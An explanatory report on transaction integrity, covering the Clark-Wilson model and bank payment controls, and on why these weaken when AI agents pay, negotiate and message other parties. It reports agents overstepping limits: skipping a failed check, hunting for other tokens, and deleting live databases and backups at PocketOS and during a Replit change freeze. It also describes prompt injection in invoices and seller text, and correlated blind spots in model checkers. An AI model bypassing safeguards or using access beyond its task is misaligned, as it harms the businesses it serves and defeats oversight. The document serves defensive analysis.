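# Transaction integrity when AI agents act independently and communicate with other parties

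## What is transaction integrity, and which controls protect it?

A transaction, such as a payment or an order, has integrity when it meets four conditions. Someone with the power to authorise it has done so, either for this action or for a class of actions that includes it. It does what that party meant. It happens completely and only once. A reliable record lets others prove all this afterwards. The idea has roots in computer security and in the control of company accounts. For most of its history, it applied to people, who approve steps one at a time, and programs, which follow fixed rules. AI agents, which use a language model to choose their own steps towards a goal, have now begun to place orders and make payments too. Most of the bank and checkout controls they encounter were designed before such agents existed.

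Each of the four demands can fail while the other three hold. Suppose a supplier invoices a small firm £940 for 40 boxes of paper. If the clerk forges the manager's approval, the supplier gets the right sum for the right goods, but nobody with authority approved the payment. If the manager approves the invoice but the office needed only four boxes, the purchase is authorised but still a mistake. The bank might debit the firm and fail to credit the supplier, or send the money twice. Even if the payment goes through correctly, the firm is exposed if the supplier denies receiving it and nobody can show who approved what, or where the money went.

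Authorisation and intent are easy to confuse. A good record can settle whether somebody permitted a transaction, but the permission captures what they wanted only as well as its wording and limits allow.

### Atomicity and the Clark-Wilson model

A transfer of £940 subtracts the money from one balance and then adds it to another, and a crash between the two changes would make the money disappear. Databases prevent this through atomicity, which means that either both changes take effect or neither does. A typical database writes the changes to a log before it applies them, and they become final only once the log holds a "commit" entry. If the machine fails before that point, the database discards or reverses the partial work when it restarts.

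Atomicity does not prevent duplicates. If the clerk's connection drops and the clerk presses "pay" again, the bank may receive two complete transfers. The usual remedy is to attach a unique reference to every request. If the bank has already processed that reference, it returns the earlier result without moving more money. Atomicity is also hard to extend across organisations. The firm's ledger, the bank and the supplier's stock system do not commit as a single transaction, so a failure between them requires retries and compensating steps.

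In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a broader account of integrity in a paper comparing military and commercial security. They argued that earlier research had served the military's need for confidentiality and neglected the commercial need for integrity. That October, 38 researchers, system designers, security managers and consultants met in Massachusetts to test their proposal. The proceedings, Katzke and Ruthberg's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989), set out the Clark-Wilson model as nine rules.

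The model separates trusted data, such as account balances, from untrusted data, such as an invoice that someone has just typed in. Four of the rules are for the system to enforce as it runs:

- Users may change trusted data only through approved programs, never directly.
- They may run only the operations for which they hold explicit permission.
- The system must authenticate each user's identity.
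- Only a security officer may change the permissions.

The other five are properties that somebody has to certify about the system:

- Trusted data agree with the real world.
- Each approved program takes the data from one valid state to another.
- The system keeps duties separate.
- Every operation leaves an entry in a log that users cannot tamper with.
- Programs validate untrusted input or reject it.

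Clark and Wilson tried to put as much as possible into the first group, because certification is generally much harder to achieve than enforcement.

Transaction integrity depends mainly on three mechanisms. The first is the well-formed transaction. The standard example is double-entry bookkeeping, in which every entry has an equal counter-entry and the pair goes through "completely, or not at all". The second is the audit log, which auditors use to assign responsibility after the fact and trace how the data reached their present state. The third is separation of duties, which bars whoever prepares a transaction from also approving it. In the workshop's purchasing example, four different people submit the requisition, issue the purchase order, receive the goods and authorise the payment, so a fraud would need accomplices. The rule also bars programmers from using their own software in live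 operation.

Each permission in the model can be written as a triple (*u*, *p*, *d*), meaning that user *u* may run program *p* on data *d*. The clerk holds (clerk, enter invoice, purchase ledger) and the manager holds (manager, approve payment, purchase ledger). Each may only run the permitted program on the ledger and has no direct right over the ledger itself. Separation of duties then requires that, across all the triples, no user holds both the "enter" and the "approve" permission.

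In their summary of the workshop, Donn Parker and Peter Neumann of SRI International wrote that the model relies so heavily on software because systems, unlike people, can be programmed in advance and are highly predictable. The approved programs therefore limit what people can do.

### Controls from payments and accounting

Banks and accountants developed similar controls through practical experience. Authentication uses a password, a registered phone or a fingerprint to establish who is giving an instruction. Approval limits cap the amount each person may release alone. For example, a manager might approve payments of up to £1,000 and a director anything above that.

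Authentication on its own leaves a gap, because a criminal who intercepts a valid login can change the payment behind it. Many banks close the gap with a code tied to the amount and the payee. In outline, the customer's device computes

*c* = *f*(*k*, amount, payee, *n*)

where *k* is a secret key that only the device and the bank can use, *n* is a number that never repeats, and *f* is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The bank computes the same function from the payment it has received and compares the results. If anyone has altered the sum or the account number, the codes differ and the payment fails. The changing number *n* stops a thief from using an old code again. European and British payment rules call this "dynamic linking" and require it for many online payments. British banks also run a name check, Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer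 types with the name on the receiving account before the money leaves.

These controls all act before payment, and audit trails and reconciliation catch what gets past them. An audit trail is a dated record of who entered, changed and approved each item. Reconciliation compares the firm's ledger, line by line, with a record that somebody else keeps, usually the bank statement. Because the two records are kept independently, a false entry has to appear in both to escape notice.

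### The £940 invoice, step by step

Suppose the firm did want 40 boxes. The supplier delivers them and sends its invoice. The clerk signs in to the accounting software, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and enters it. The software finds no earlier invoice with the same number and makes two entries, £940 of office costs and £940 owed to the supplier. The manager, who may approve up to £1,000, finds the invoice in a queue, recognises the supplier and releases the payment. The bank confirms that the instruction comes from the manager, checks the supplier's name against the account, and shows the amount and payee on the manager's phone. The manager confirms, and the bank sends the money. The software then clears the £940 debt in the ledger and reduces the firm's recorded bank balance by the same sum. At the end of the month, a bookkeeper matches the £940 on the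 bank statement to the ledger.

| Control | Demand it serves | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and authentication | Authorised | Whoever holds the password or phone is also the one making the decision |
| Clerk enters, manager approves | Authorised, as intended | Two people judge separately and would have to collude to cheat |
| £1,000 approval limit | Authorised | A person releases few enough payments for a cap on each to restrain the total |
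| Order, delivery note and invoice agree | As intended | The clerk knows what the firm wanted, or can ask |
| Payee name check | As intended | Somebody reads the warning and stops |
| Code tied to amount and payee | Authorised, as intended | The manager looks at the screen before confirming |
| Duplicate check and paired ledger entries | Complete and once | Very little, except that nobody re-enters the invoice under a new number |
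| Audit trail | Provable afterwards | A named person stands behind each entry and can explain it |
| Reconciliation | Complete and once, provable afterwards | Somebody outside the payment follows up differences while the money is still recoverable |

Controls protect some parts of transaction integrity better than others. Software secures completeness almost unaided, as long as people don't interfere. Intent has no mechanism of its own and depends on the clerk, the manager or the bookkeeper noticing that a figure or a name seems wrong. This is a real safeguard, because people in a small firm know a great deal that no form records, such as how much paper the office uses in a year, but it is weak, because a manager with a long queue may approve everything in it unread.

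Proof after the fact also depends on people, though less visibly. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes two kinds of evidence that an auditor may want: an explanation of why an action occurred, and the means to reconstruct the process that led to it. Lenders have traditionally accounted for turning down a loan by pointing to a human underwriter or by rerunning a fixed model. The £940 payment can be accounted for in the same way, because the manager can say why the invoice looked right, and the accounting software will make the same entries from the same input next year. Han worries that an agent may provide neither kind of evidence, partly because the supplier of its underlying model can change the model at any time.

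### Agents and their degrees of autonomy

An agent works in a loop. A language model receives a goal and proposes a step, such as searching a shop's catalogue or filling in a payment form. The surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) explains that language models sample from a range of probable outputs, so the same request can produce different answers. A conventional fraud-screening model gives the same output for the same input. Agents therefore do not clearly fit Parker and Neumann's contrast between predictable systems and unpredictable people.

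Agents reach the outside world through a few common channels. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting an agent to tools and data, such as market prices, company databases and functions that execute trades. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, is a standard for messages between agents. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do, and other agents send it tasks and receive the results. The model reads whatever arrives through these channels as text, so an attacker can insert text that the agent follows as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. For example, a line on a supplier's invoice might tell the reader to use a new bank account.

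How much the older controls have to change depends on how much the agent decides alone. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on agents in commerce, reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for software with four features. It runs on one or more language models and keeps lasting control of money or payment credentials; it plans and executes transactions independently; it needs no human approval for each one; and it deals with outside systems, including other agents. The definition leaves out trading programs that follow fixed rules, chatbots that only advise, and "co-pilot" tools that wait for a person to confirm. Mao and colleagues then distinguish four levels of autonomy, to which the paper invoice adapts easily:

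- Level 0, advisory. The agent analyses and recommends, and people take every action. It reads the invoice and suggests paying it.
- Level 1, supervised. The agent carries out types of transaction that people have approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. It pays known suppliers up to £500, say, and passes the £940 invoice to the manager.
- Level 2, delegated. The agent executes a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review them periodically. It pays the £940, and the manager looks through the month's payments later.
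- Level 3, fully autonomous. People set only goals and constraints. The firm asks the agent to keep the office supplied at reasonable cost, and the agent picks the supplier, orders the paper and pays.

Han's scale also has four steps (assist, recommend, act with approval, act autonomously). It distinguishes more finely among agents that only help, but its top category covers both periodic review and no review of individual transactions, which Mao and colleagues separate. Mao and colleagues' scale is more useful for payments because the manager's approval disappears between Level 1 and Level 2, and most of the assumptions in the table depend on that approval. Han adds that the same model needs far more evidence behind it when it may refuse a loan than when it only summarises the applicant's file, which is true on either scale.

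### How far agents already buy

In September 2025, the best-known consumer product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, could find goods and prepare a purchase, but Quick and colleagues noted that it still needed the user's approval to buy and that its training led it to refuse bank transfers.

Purchases by agents grew very fast in the autumn of 2026, from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, reports that agent orders in the days around Black Friday were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, and about one in ten agent orders exceeded $500. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that agent spending through the payments company Stripe reached 115 times its level of 1 September, a pace equal to more than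 $1 billion a year. That pace, roughly $3 million a day, comes from the busiest shopping weekend of the year, so it may overstate spending in an ordinary month.

Agents still account for a tiny share of all shopping. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) put their share at about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016%. People are far more willing to use AI to choose products than to let it pay. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

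These counts provide little evidence about autonomy, because Forter includes any order that an agent completes from finding the product to paying for it, and this definition doesn't specify whether the shopper approved the final price. The counts do show which controls agents encounter. In the week of 7 September, only 15% of agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages, and the rest used protocols that let shops offer a separate checkout for software. By the week of 23 November, the share on ordinary pages had risen to 80%. Much of the change came from Muse, which Meta introduced in September and which placed 53% of agent orders in the week to 29 November. Muse browses the shop, fills the basket and types the delivery and payment details into the forms that human customers use.

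## Why do standard controls weaken when an agent acts on its own?

Suppose the firm replaces both the clerk and the manager with one agent and lets it pay suppliers under a written policy. A person looks through the payments once a month. This is Level 2 on Mao and colleagues' scale. The supplier emails its invoice for 40 boxes of paper. The agent reads it, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note, and enters it in the accounting software. Then it signs in to the bank with the firm's credentials and sends £940.

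Several controls still work when an agent acts on its own. The accounting software makes its paired entries and rejects a second invoice with the same number. The bank moves the whole sum or none of it, and the bookkeeper can match the ledger to the bank statement at the end of the month. But most of the other controls depended on somebody noticing a problem before the money left, and nobody is now in a position to do that.

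### What a valid sign-in proves

A bank's sign-in check establishes that somebody presented the right password, phone or key. When only the manager holds these, a successful sign-in is also fair evidence that the manager wanted the payment. Once an agent holds them, a sign-in no longer supports that conclusion, because the bank receives the same valid sign-in whether the manager asked for the payment, the agent misread the invoice, or hidden text in the invoice redirected the money.

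Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that major American banks had found third-party agents inside customers' accounts. Customers had often given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms of service, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Many banks could not tell whether the user had directed the agent's actions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish agents the user had authorized from agents that had gained access without permission.

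Some of the same sources described agents that appeared to act independently of their instructions. The evidence for this is weaker because the story includes no count of cases and no confirmed loss. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson also said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Several banks have restricted agents anyway, and most allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money.

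The code that ties a payment to its amount and payee has a similar weakness. It still protects against a criminal who alters the payment on its way to the bank. It also used to give the manager a last look at the amount and payee, but that benefit disappears if the agent can read the code or answer the prompt itself. The code then confirms only that the bank received the payment the agent proposed.

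The payee name check works only if whoever sees a mismatch stops. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of misbehaviour by Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In one case, a command to release new software failed an automatic check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. An agent with an invoice to pay could treat a name warning the same way, as an obstacle to finishing its task.

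### Fraud detection built around human habits

Banks also screen for suspicious payments by checking each one against the customer's usual hours, devices, typing speed and route through the website. An agent that signs in from a data centre at 3 a.m. and fills in a form in two seconds looks like a criminal's script, even when the customer sent the agent.

Automated behavior can quickly lose its value as a sign of fraud once honest customers use agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that one session in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that half of fraudulent sessions look automated but only one honest session in 1,000 does. If the bank flags every session that looks automated, about one in 21 flagged sessions is fraudulent, which is a workable rate for investigators. If agents come to carry out a tenth of honest sessions, the proportion falls to about one in 2,000, and the bank must either block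 its customers' agents or stop using the signal.

Dropping the signal would leave little to replace it. When an attacker takes control of an agent through text it reads, the software, servers and typing speed stay the same, so the session looks much like any other the agent carries out.

### Access that outlasts the instruction

A permission in the Clark-Wilson model specifies a user, a program and some data, but not the task in hand. The bank or server checks whether the credential permits an action, but the user cares whether today's instruction covers it. This difference is usually harmless with a human clerk, who knows what the job is and would expect trouble for straying from it. An agent that meets an obstacle may try any permitted action that seems to lead towards its goal, even one the instruction doesn't cover.

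This happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental companies. Its founder, Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. According to Abdelwahab, who described the case for the hosting company Railway, the agent found an access token (which works like a password for programs) on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume that held live data. Railway's system authenticated the request and carried it out, as it would have for any program with that token.

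Crane wrote in a post, copied on Readwise, that the firm had created the token for routine work on internet domains and did not know it could also delete live data. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. At first, the latest copy the firm could recover was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

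Authentication worked correctly throughout, but PocketOS lacked a token limited to domain work, and Railway lacked a pause before an irreversible step. Railway (2026) described the token as long-lived and valid for the whole account. The company's web dashboard, which people use, already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, which agents use, erased them at once. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane also put more weight on these surrounding systems than on the model's decision.

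An instruction to stop is not a sufficient control either. The newsletter AI Eng Simplified reports that in July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted company records during a declared freeze on changes. The freeze evidently had not removed the agent's ability to delete.

Anthropic's incident log contains less dramatic versions of the same problem. One user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to cancel it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent hit a sign-in error and began searching the machine for other tokens. Similarly, an agent told to pay the paper supplier might choose between two firms with similar names, or use whichever account it could open.

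Permissions can also become outdated without anyone making a mistake. Donald Kossmann is chief technology officer of Chargebacks911, a payment-disputes company with a commercial interest in such disputes. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, he warns of "intent drift", in which an agent stays within its permissions while the user's wishes change. If the firm moves most of its records online in June, an agent with permission to keep the office supplied may go on buying 40 boxes a month.

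The agent can change as well. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, but that was enough to cross the loan threshold. A payment agent that a firm approved after a trial in spring may therefore make different decisions by summer under the same permission. Han argues that firms should renew an agent's authority whenever its model, its set-up or the evidence they keep about its decisions changes materially.

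### A valid transfer of the wrong amount

The PocketOS agent used a token that its task did not require. In a February 2026 case, the agent was authorized to use the money. Its owner knew that it gave away small sums and let it continue, but it then sent roughly a thousand times too much.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000, access to trading and a social media account. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent five per cent of the supply. The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sent them to people who asked for money.

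*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's owner, pashpashpash, traces the mistake to a crash. A software tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit, which stopped the conversation from loading, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent reread its old messages and picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but it had never saved a note that it already owned about 52 million of them.

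A stranger then asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of tokens but checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook the entire balance of 52 million tokens for what it had just bought and sent them all. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* valued the transfer at about $441,000. The recipient sold the tokens for around $40,000, so the market price greatly overstated what a quick sale could raise.

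There was no attacker in this case. The wallet's credentials were valid, and the transfer went through completely and only once. The only failure was that the amount didn't match what was intended. No record of the planned amount was kept outside the agent, and no program compared the transfer with such a record. When the firm buys paper, its purchase order provides that record. Somebody writes down 40 boxes before the invoice arrives, so the figure doesn't depend on the memory of the person paying.

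### Human approval at 400 payments a day

Having a manager approve each payment the agent prepares works well for one invoice, but is hard to do carefully for hundreds. If the agent proposes 400 payments a day and the manager spends 30 seconds on each, barely enough to open an invoice and compare it with the order, approval takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. A manager who wants to finish in half an hour has 4.5 seconds per payment, which is enough to read a name and an amount but not to check the invoice.

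The best data on how people approve agents' requests come from programming. Claude Code traditionally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first found that users accepted 93% of these requests, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless and deserved approval, so these rates do not prove that users were careless.

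An experiment in the same post gives firmer evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests. A manager who spends 30 seconds approving each payment would get through 50 requests in 25 minutes.

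If 2% of the agent's 400 daily payments are wrong, eight bad payments reach the manager each day. The manager would stop about one of them at the testers' average rate, or one every two or three days at their rate late in a session. These figures may be too pessimistic for a small firm, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and a strange payee is easier to recognise than a dangerous line of code. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a product reason to run the comparison, since it was about to replace these requests with an automated check.

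Many users turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this type, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Accounts staff do similar things when they raise the approval limit or release a whole batch of payments with one click. A limit on each payment offers little protection anyway, because an agent can send dozens of £940 payments in a morning without any of them exceeding £1,000.

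Users treat larger decisions differently. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than concern about danger, but they show that people read the plans before answering. A manager might therefore do better with one daily list of new suppliers, changed bank details and unusual sums than with 400 separate requests.

### When maker and checker share a model

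A firm that cannot spare the manager may ask a second agent to approve what the first one prepares. On paper, this restores separation of duties. Its value depends on a simple product:

share of payments that are wrong and still go out = *e* × *m*

where *e* is the maker's error rate and *m* is the share of those errors that the checker misses. Suppose the maker errs in 2% of payments. A checker that misses 10% of the errors lets through 0.2% of all payments, or fewer than one a day out of 400. A checker that misses 80% lets through 1.6%, or more than six a day, and with no checker at all the number would be eight.

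*m* refers to this particular maker's errors. A checker may miss only 10% of a varied set of mistakes and still miss most of the ones that a copy of itself makes. If the layout of an invoice leads the maker to read a price per box as a price per pallet, the same layout will probably mislead the checker. Separation of duties assumes that fraud requires two people to collude, but two copies of one model can make the same mistake without any contact, and a single instruction injected into the invoice can mislead both.

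Research on models that check their own work supports this concern. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites tests by Tsui (2025) on 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when they were presented as outside material. This result is partly encouraging because it suggests that the models often knew enough to spot their mistakes and might do so if the work were presented differently.

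In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to answer questions about medical scans and then judge proposed answers in a new conversation. Even in a new conversation, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. To test whether the models were lenient in general or only towards their own answers, Jin and colleagues gave each model the wrong answers of all six, with the source hidden. Every model favoured its own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times higher than for other models' errors. A model that accepted half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

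Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much either. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the model repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. Medical images are unusually hard for these models, and the six models were fairly small, so the 71.0% figure probably overstates how often a current model would pass a bad invoice. The models' preference for their own errors is more worrying for payments, because it remained after statistical adjustment for how lenient each model was.

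Adding more copies as checkers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 60% of the maker's errors fall in a blind spot that all the copies share, and each copy independently misses 10% of the rest. One checker misses 64% of the errors, two miss 60.4%, and the share missed never falls below 60%, however many are added. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* calls this kind of limit a blind-spot ceiling.

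Using a model from another company should shrink the shared blind spot, but it doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. Even independent models would agree more often than random guesses, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A firm that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

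*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the arrangement more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 texts written by one model, a mix of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by that same model, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model did no better than the original.

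The checker's task may matter as much as the choice of model. Jin and colleagues cut false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points, compared with the best alternative method, without changing the model. They turned each proposed answer into one narrow visual question, had the model record what it saw without being shown the proposed answer, and based the verdict on that record. A checker asked "Is this payment correct?" about an invoice may repeat the maker's reasoning. Asking "Which account number is printed here?" leaves much less reasoning to repeat, and ordinary software can compare the reply with the number on file.

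### The case for replacing the tired manager

All of these comparisons should be with people as they actually work. People also mistype account numbers, approve invoices they have not read and forget what they ordered, and clerks sometimes conspire with suppliers. An agent does not get bored when it checks many invoices, and it has no personal ties to suppliers.

Some of the best evidence against human approval also supports automation. When Anthropic gave its automated checker the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen, it blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Since August 2026, the checker has been the default for many Claude Code users, replacing individual approval.

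Data from real use suggest the same, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. A model graded the harm. Users also chose which mode to work in, and the flagged sessions are not a random sample, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of work involved.

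When Anthropic first described the checker, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same model family as the agent it supervised. It still missed only 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, probably because it sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it. Anthropic found that the checker did worse on these cases when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that a checker given a different question and different information from the agent can avoid much of the shared-model problem that Jin and colleagues found.

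The table below applies each miss rate to the firm's eight wrong payments a day. It is only a rough guide to scale, because none of the tests involved payments and they used very different kinds of error.

| Check on the agent's payments | Errors missed | Wrong payments sent per day |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 8.0 |
| Human approver after 50 or more requests (Anthropic) | about 95% | 7.6 |
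| Human approver, average (Anthropic) | 86.4% | 6.9 |
| Same model, medical images (Jin and colleagues) | 71.0% | 5.7 |
| Same model, own errors (Tsui) | 64.5% | 5.2 |
| Two reviews by different models (Song) | 43.3% | 3.5 |
| Automated checker, real cases of overreach (Anthropic) | 17% | 1.4 |

The automated checker also blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. At that rate, it would hold up fewer than two legitimate payments a day.

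When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its checker had allowed, it found that in most cases the checker had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said earlier for consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes to a program, and the checker took this to cover overwriting the project's shared history. Similarly, "Pay whatever we owe the paper supplier" may or may not authorise paying an invoice for £9,400. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says its checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reads every request carefully.

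## What changes when agents can message and trade with other parties?

The paper supplier's invoice was a single document, and the firm's agent could only pay it or not. Suppose the agent can also write to several suppliers, ask what they charge for 40 boxes, negotiate, and hand parts of the job to other agents. Some suppliers reply through their own agents. This could well help the firm. Few people would ring five suppliers to save £30 on paper, but an agent can message all five in a minute and ask about discounts that no website lists.

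Letting agents message and trade with other parties also gives those parties more influence over the payment. In a conventional ordering system, a supplier fills in a few fields, such as a price and a stock level, and software checks that each value is plausible. A supplier that bargains with an agent sends whole paragraphs, which the agent reads alongside the firm's instructions before deciding what to pay. The Clark-Wilson integrity model requires programs to validate untrusted input or reject it. An agent can't validate a sales pitch, because no rule defines a valid one, and it can't bargain if it rejects the supplier's messages.

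### Persuasion in the seller's text

At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market to study such exchanges. Some agents shopped for customers who wanted a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and others answered for the businesses. The agents could search, send messages, propose orders, pay and receive replies. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each purchase earned the customer

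utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what the customer would gain from getting everything on the list, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. A purchase that misses one requirement therefore costs the full price and brings no benefit.

Communication worked well when the search was easy. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total utility when they were given the three best-matching businesses. But when an ordinary keyword search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

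Bansal and colleagues then added manipulative text to some business descriptions. Some of it used old sales tricks, such as fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about rivals. The rest was prompt injection, ranging from a simple command to choose the business to a fake emergency warning about its competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, but when the dishonest restaurant used the fake emergency warning, it received an average of 1.6 out of three possible payments. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment.

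The fake awards and reviews also won extra business from the small open models. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss them, because they contain none. They are false advertising, which fools people too. The models in the experiment are now at least a year old, and the strongest already resisted well, so the risk is probably greatest for users of small, cheap models.

Speed had a larger effect than persuasion. In tests with three businesses, agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, the model most willing to consider later offers, still chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third's 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues warn that this habit could shut out better offers that arrive later, though taking the first of several equal offers does the customer no harm. A paper supplier could win the firm's order by replying a second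 sooner, and the payment would still be authorised and within the limit.

### Bargaining past a limit

An agent that negotiates also has to know when to stop. In an early test, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (*The Automated but Risky Game*, 2025) had nine language models bargain as both buyers and sellers, each against every model including itself. They sampled 50 products from a set of 100 cars, electronic devices and properties. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

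Each buyer had one of five budgets. For the firm's paper, with a list price of £940 and a cost of £700, the budgets would have been £1,128, £940, £820, £700 and £560. Zhu and colleagues instructed buyers to reject any price above their budget and sellers to refuse any price below cost. The table gives the share of all negotiations in which they found that a model broke its limit.

| Model | As buyer, exceeded the budget | As seller, sold below cost |
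|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyers exceeded their budgets only at the three budgets below the list price, where Qwen2.5-7B must have overspent in about one negotiation in five. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both sides, so the only correct outcome was to walk away, but some agents still made a deal.

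In other failures, some buyers with the largest budget broke no limit but paid more than the list price, as if the firm's agent had paid £1,100 for paper advertised at £940. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and both Qwen models sometimes overpaid in this way, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not. A spending cap cannot prevent such a loss, and can lead to one if the seller learns the cap.

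Buyers also bargained less when they had a generous budget. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the budget where they bargained least than at the one where they bargained hardest. Some buyers with low budgets kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until they reached the 30-round limit. This deadlock was most common with weaker models, especially Qwen2.5-7B. It wastes computing time and can leave the firm without paper, but the buyer doesn't misspend any money.

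Newer models do much better at avoiding deals that lose money. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller of goods for resale. They compared the results with a benchmark from game theory, in which each side always bargains in its own best interest and learns from the other's offers. The two sides had to agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Their profits were

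buyer's profit = 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*

seller's profit = *T* − 30*q*

where *D* is the uncertain number of units that customers will want and E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the average number the buyer will sell. The agents knew these formulas, and their instructions told them to reject any contract that would lose them money.

The buyer's calculation is easy to get wrong. Suppose a buyer expects demand of about 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and orders 40. It will sell only about 36 on average, because some units go unsold when demand is low and it has no extra units to sell when demand is high. Its expected revenue is about $2,160, so if it pays $2,300 it loses about $140 on average, even though selling all 40 would bring in $2,400. In 79% of the 138 loss-making contracts in the main experiment, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue.

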